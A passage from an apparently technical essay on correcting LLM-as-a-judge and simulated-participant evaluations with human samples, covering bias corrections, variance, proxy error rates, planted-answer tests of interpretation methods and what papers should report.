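On these 400, the proxy's rate is 85% and the true rate is 76%, so the proxy is 9 points too high. The corrected rate for the 10,000 is 84 − 9 = 75%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance of this estimate. If p is the proxy's rate on n items and people read m others, it can be written as

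variance = p(1 − p)/n + (disagreement rate − bias²)/m

The proxy and the people disagree on 68 of the 400 items, or 17%. The variance is therefore 0.84 × 0.16/10,000 + (0.17 − 0.09²)/400 = 0.00042, which gives a 95% margin of 4.0 points. Without the proxy, the 400 human readings would give 76% with a margin of 4.2 points. The correction removes the bias, but the 10,000 proxy readings add only as much precision as about 36 more human readings would.

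A better proxy narrows the margin considerably. Suppose it agrees with people on 97% of the 400 items, and its rate on those items is 77% where theirs is 76%. If its rate on the 10,000 is 76%, the corrected rate is again 75%, but the margin is now 1.9 points. Matching that margin with human readings alone would take a sample of nearly 2,000.

A worse proxy can do harm. With 80% agreement and the same 9-point bias, the margin would be 4.4 points, worse than ignoring the proxy. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the proxy:

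corrected rate = people's rate + λ × (proxy's rate on the large set − proxy's rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the proxy. In the first example, with 83% agreement, the best λ is about 0.56, which gives a corrected rate of 75.4% with a margin of 3.7 points.

However many more translations the proxy reads, even the best λ can't make the human sample worth more than 1/(1 − r²) times its actual size, where r is the correlation between the proxy's answers and people's. For the table above, r is 0.49, so the 400 human readings can never be worth more than about 523.

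Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can at most halve the human labour needed when it is no better at the task than the model it grades. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Judges are therefore least able to save human labour on the newest and most capable systems.

### Carrying a correction over to another method

The subtraction of 9 points applies only to translations like those in the sample. An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, relies on the proxy's two separate success rates. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of understood translations that it recognises as such, here 288/304 = 0.95. Its specificity, q₀, is the same share for translations that people don't understand, here 44/96 = 0.46. The corrected rate is then

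(proxy's rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose that people understand only half of the translations from a second method and that the proxy's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The proxy would then give this method a score of 74%. Subtracting 9 points leaves 65%, which is 15 points too high, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this estimator because it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

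The correction widens the margin of error. For the original 10,000 translations, the formula gives 73.5% with a margin of about 8 points, nearly twice that of the human readings alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before this correction can improve on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

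A judge may also make different errors on different systems. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In biology, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Comparing methods therefore requires human readings of each method's output, at least until researchers have shown that the proxy's error rates are stable.

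Other work addresses more specific problems:

- Most of these methods assume that researchers choose what people read without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.
- *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects a judge's confidence for many groups of items at once, including answers from its own model family.
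- *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of chatbot comparisons, so it trains a classifier to pick out the comparisons on which the two are likely to agree.
- *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides a way to calculate how many human labels a study needs for a given precision. It considers replacing people acceptable for well-defined, low-stakes tasks, but keeps expert ratings as the standard in areas such as safety assessment.

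Subtracting an average error improves the estimate for a whole set of translations. It doesn't identify which of the 10,000 people would misunderstand, so it doesn't help an auditor who relies on one particular description.

### Language models in place of participants

Researchers in psychology and product testing have asked whether a language model can stand in for people without new human data each time. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) cites earlier work in which models given interviews with real people reproduced some survey answers and experimental results. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that imitate particular individuals and found them most defensible for reproducing broad patterns of meaning and people's response profiles, especially when the prompt contained plenty of relevant information.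 In a test of human judgment, these models behaved more like the rational agents of economic theory than like people.

The broadest comparison is Hu, Baumann and colleagues' *SimBench* (2025), which covers 45 models and 20 datasets, from moral dilemmas to economic choices. Scores are based on the total variation distance between the predicted and actual distributions of people's answers. A model gets 100 for an exact match and 0 if it does no better than assuming that every answer is equally common. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

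These models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones probably do better, since scores rose with model size and correlated at 0.94 with a test of knowledge and reasoning, but extra reasoning time did not help. Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. A listener model has to predict the divided cases well too, because researchers would want to know when readers disagree about a description.

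Wang and Hu tested whether models reproduce people's reliance on AI. In the original study, people saw the start of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The published results give the share who relied on it, broken down by five subject areas and three levels of how confidently the answer was worded. Mistral Small, the best open-weight model Wang and Hu tested this way, was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subject areas were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have been off by 4.6.

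Another model, Qwen 72B, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human rates but was off by 30.9 points on average. It might help researchers choose which conditions to study first, but it couldn't replace measuring the human rates. The human data contained only averages, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which wording went with which question.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated and real customers of an AI shopping assistant. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, so that the assistant's success rate with simulated customers was 50% overall. The table shows the results with real customers in the United States and the average gap between the simulated and real rates at each level, weighted by the number of human attempts.

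| Real customers | Success rate | Average gap by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

For the first group, the simulation's overall rate was almost exactly right, but its rate at a typical level was off by more than 11 points. Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulation, because each level's simulated rate came from only five runs per task. The small number of runs can't explain the difference between the two groups, since both were compared with the same simulated rates.

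The assistant's success rate depended on which model simulated the customer, too. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real ones.

A model trained on human data may not answer new questions as people do. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded questions slightly, in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then differed notably from people's. This was true even of Centaur, a model fine-tuned on responses from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking models against people for every new application, which seems right given how much the results of replacement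 tests vary between tasks. A check on one task supports little beyond using the proxy on similar items with similar readers.

### Planting the right answer

Human readers can't determine what a neuron or vector really encodes. Researchers can instead build a system whose messages or features have meanings they chose, then test whether an interpretation method recovers those meanings. Examples include Zhang and Wang's 80 artificial features and the models trained to hint at a secret word.

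In the driving game, a researcher could program one car to send a certain vector only when it is within ten metres of the junction. The translator receives the vectors and the record of the game, but not the rule. The researcher then compares its output with the rule. Harder cases would be more informative:

- a meaning that no phrase in the translator's list expresses, to see whether the method reports a poor match or returns a confident wrong phrase
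- two meanings that nearly always occur together, to see whether the method can tell them apart
- a vector that carries information the receiving car ignores, to see whether the method wrongly credits it with an effect on that car

Planted answers can test statistical methods too. Omar and colleagues generated true labels, then gave simulated annotators and a simulated model known error rates. With 200 items, their test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the annotators and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. This check is rarely possible with real data, because the true labels are usually unknown.

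Planted meanings tend to be simpler than those a network learns for itself. A network may spread one concept over many units, or use a concept that has no name. If a method fails to recover a simple planted rule, that is strong evidence against it, but success is weaker evidence that the method works on learned meanings.

Recovering the rule also does not show that people would understand the result. Suppose the translator returns "near the junction" for the ten-metre rule. The researcher marks this as correct, but readers may still think the car is forty metres away. The researcher can test this by showing people the phrase and asking how far away they think the car is. The researcher can then compare their answers with the proxy's prediction to check the model of readers, and with the planted distance to check the account of the system.

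### What a paper should report

For each method, the most useful thing a paper can print is a table of the four counts used in the translation example. Readers can calculate the agreement rate, Cohen's kappa, the direction of the bias and both corrections from these counts, but they can't calculate the other figures from an agreement rate of 83% alone.

The paper should also describe the readers, their instructions and how often they agreed with one another on the same items. It should give the proxy's exact model version and prompt and, if the proxy picked the best of many candidates, the number of candidates. It should explain how the researchers chose the items that people read, and whether they chose them before or after any search or training against the proxy.

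Papers should report scores before and after correction, with a margin that allows for the limited number of human readings. When a paper compares methods, Fiedler recommends reporting q₀ + q₁ − 1 for each method and the difference between methods, with confidence intervals. Papers should also report the scores from the explanation-free, shuffled and label-leakage controls beside the main result.

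Researchers who haven't tested human readers can still report their proxy's score, as long as they claim only something about the proxy. For example, they could report that Llama 3 70B picked the right scene from 86% of the descriptions. If they wrote that the descriptions are easy to understand, they would be making an untested prediction about people.
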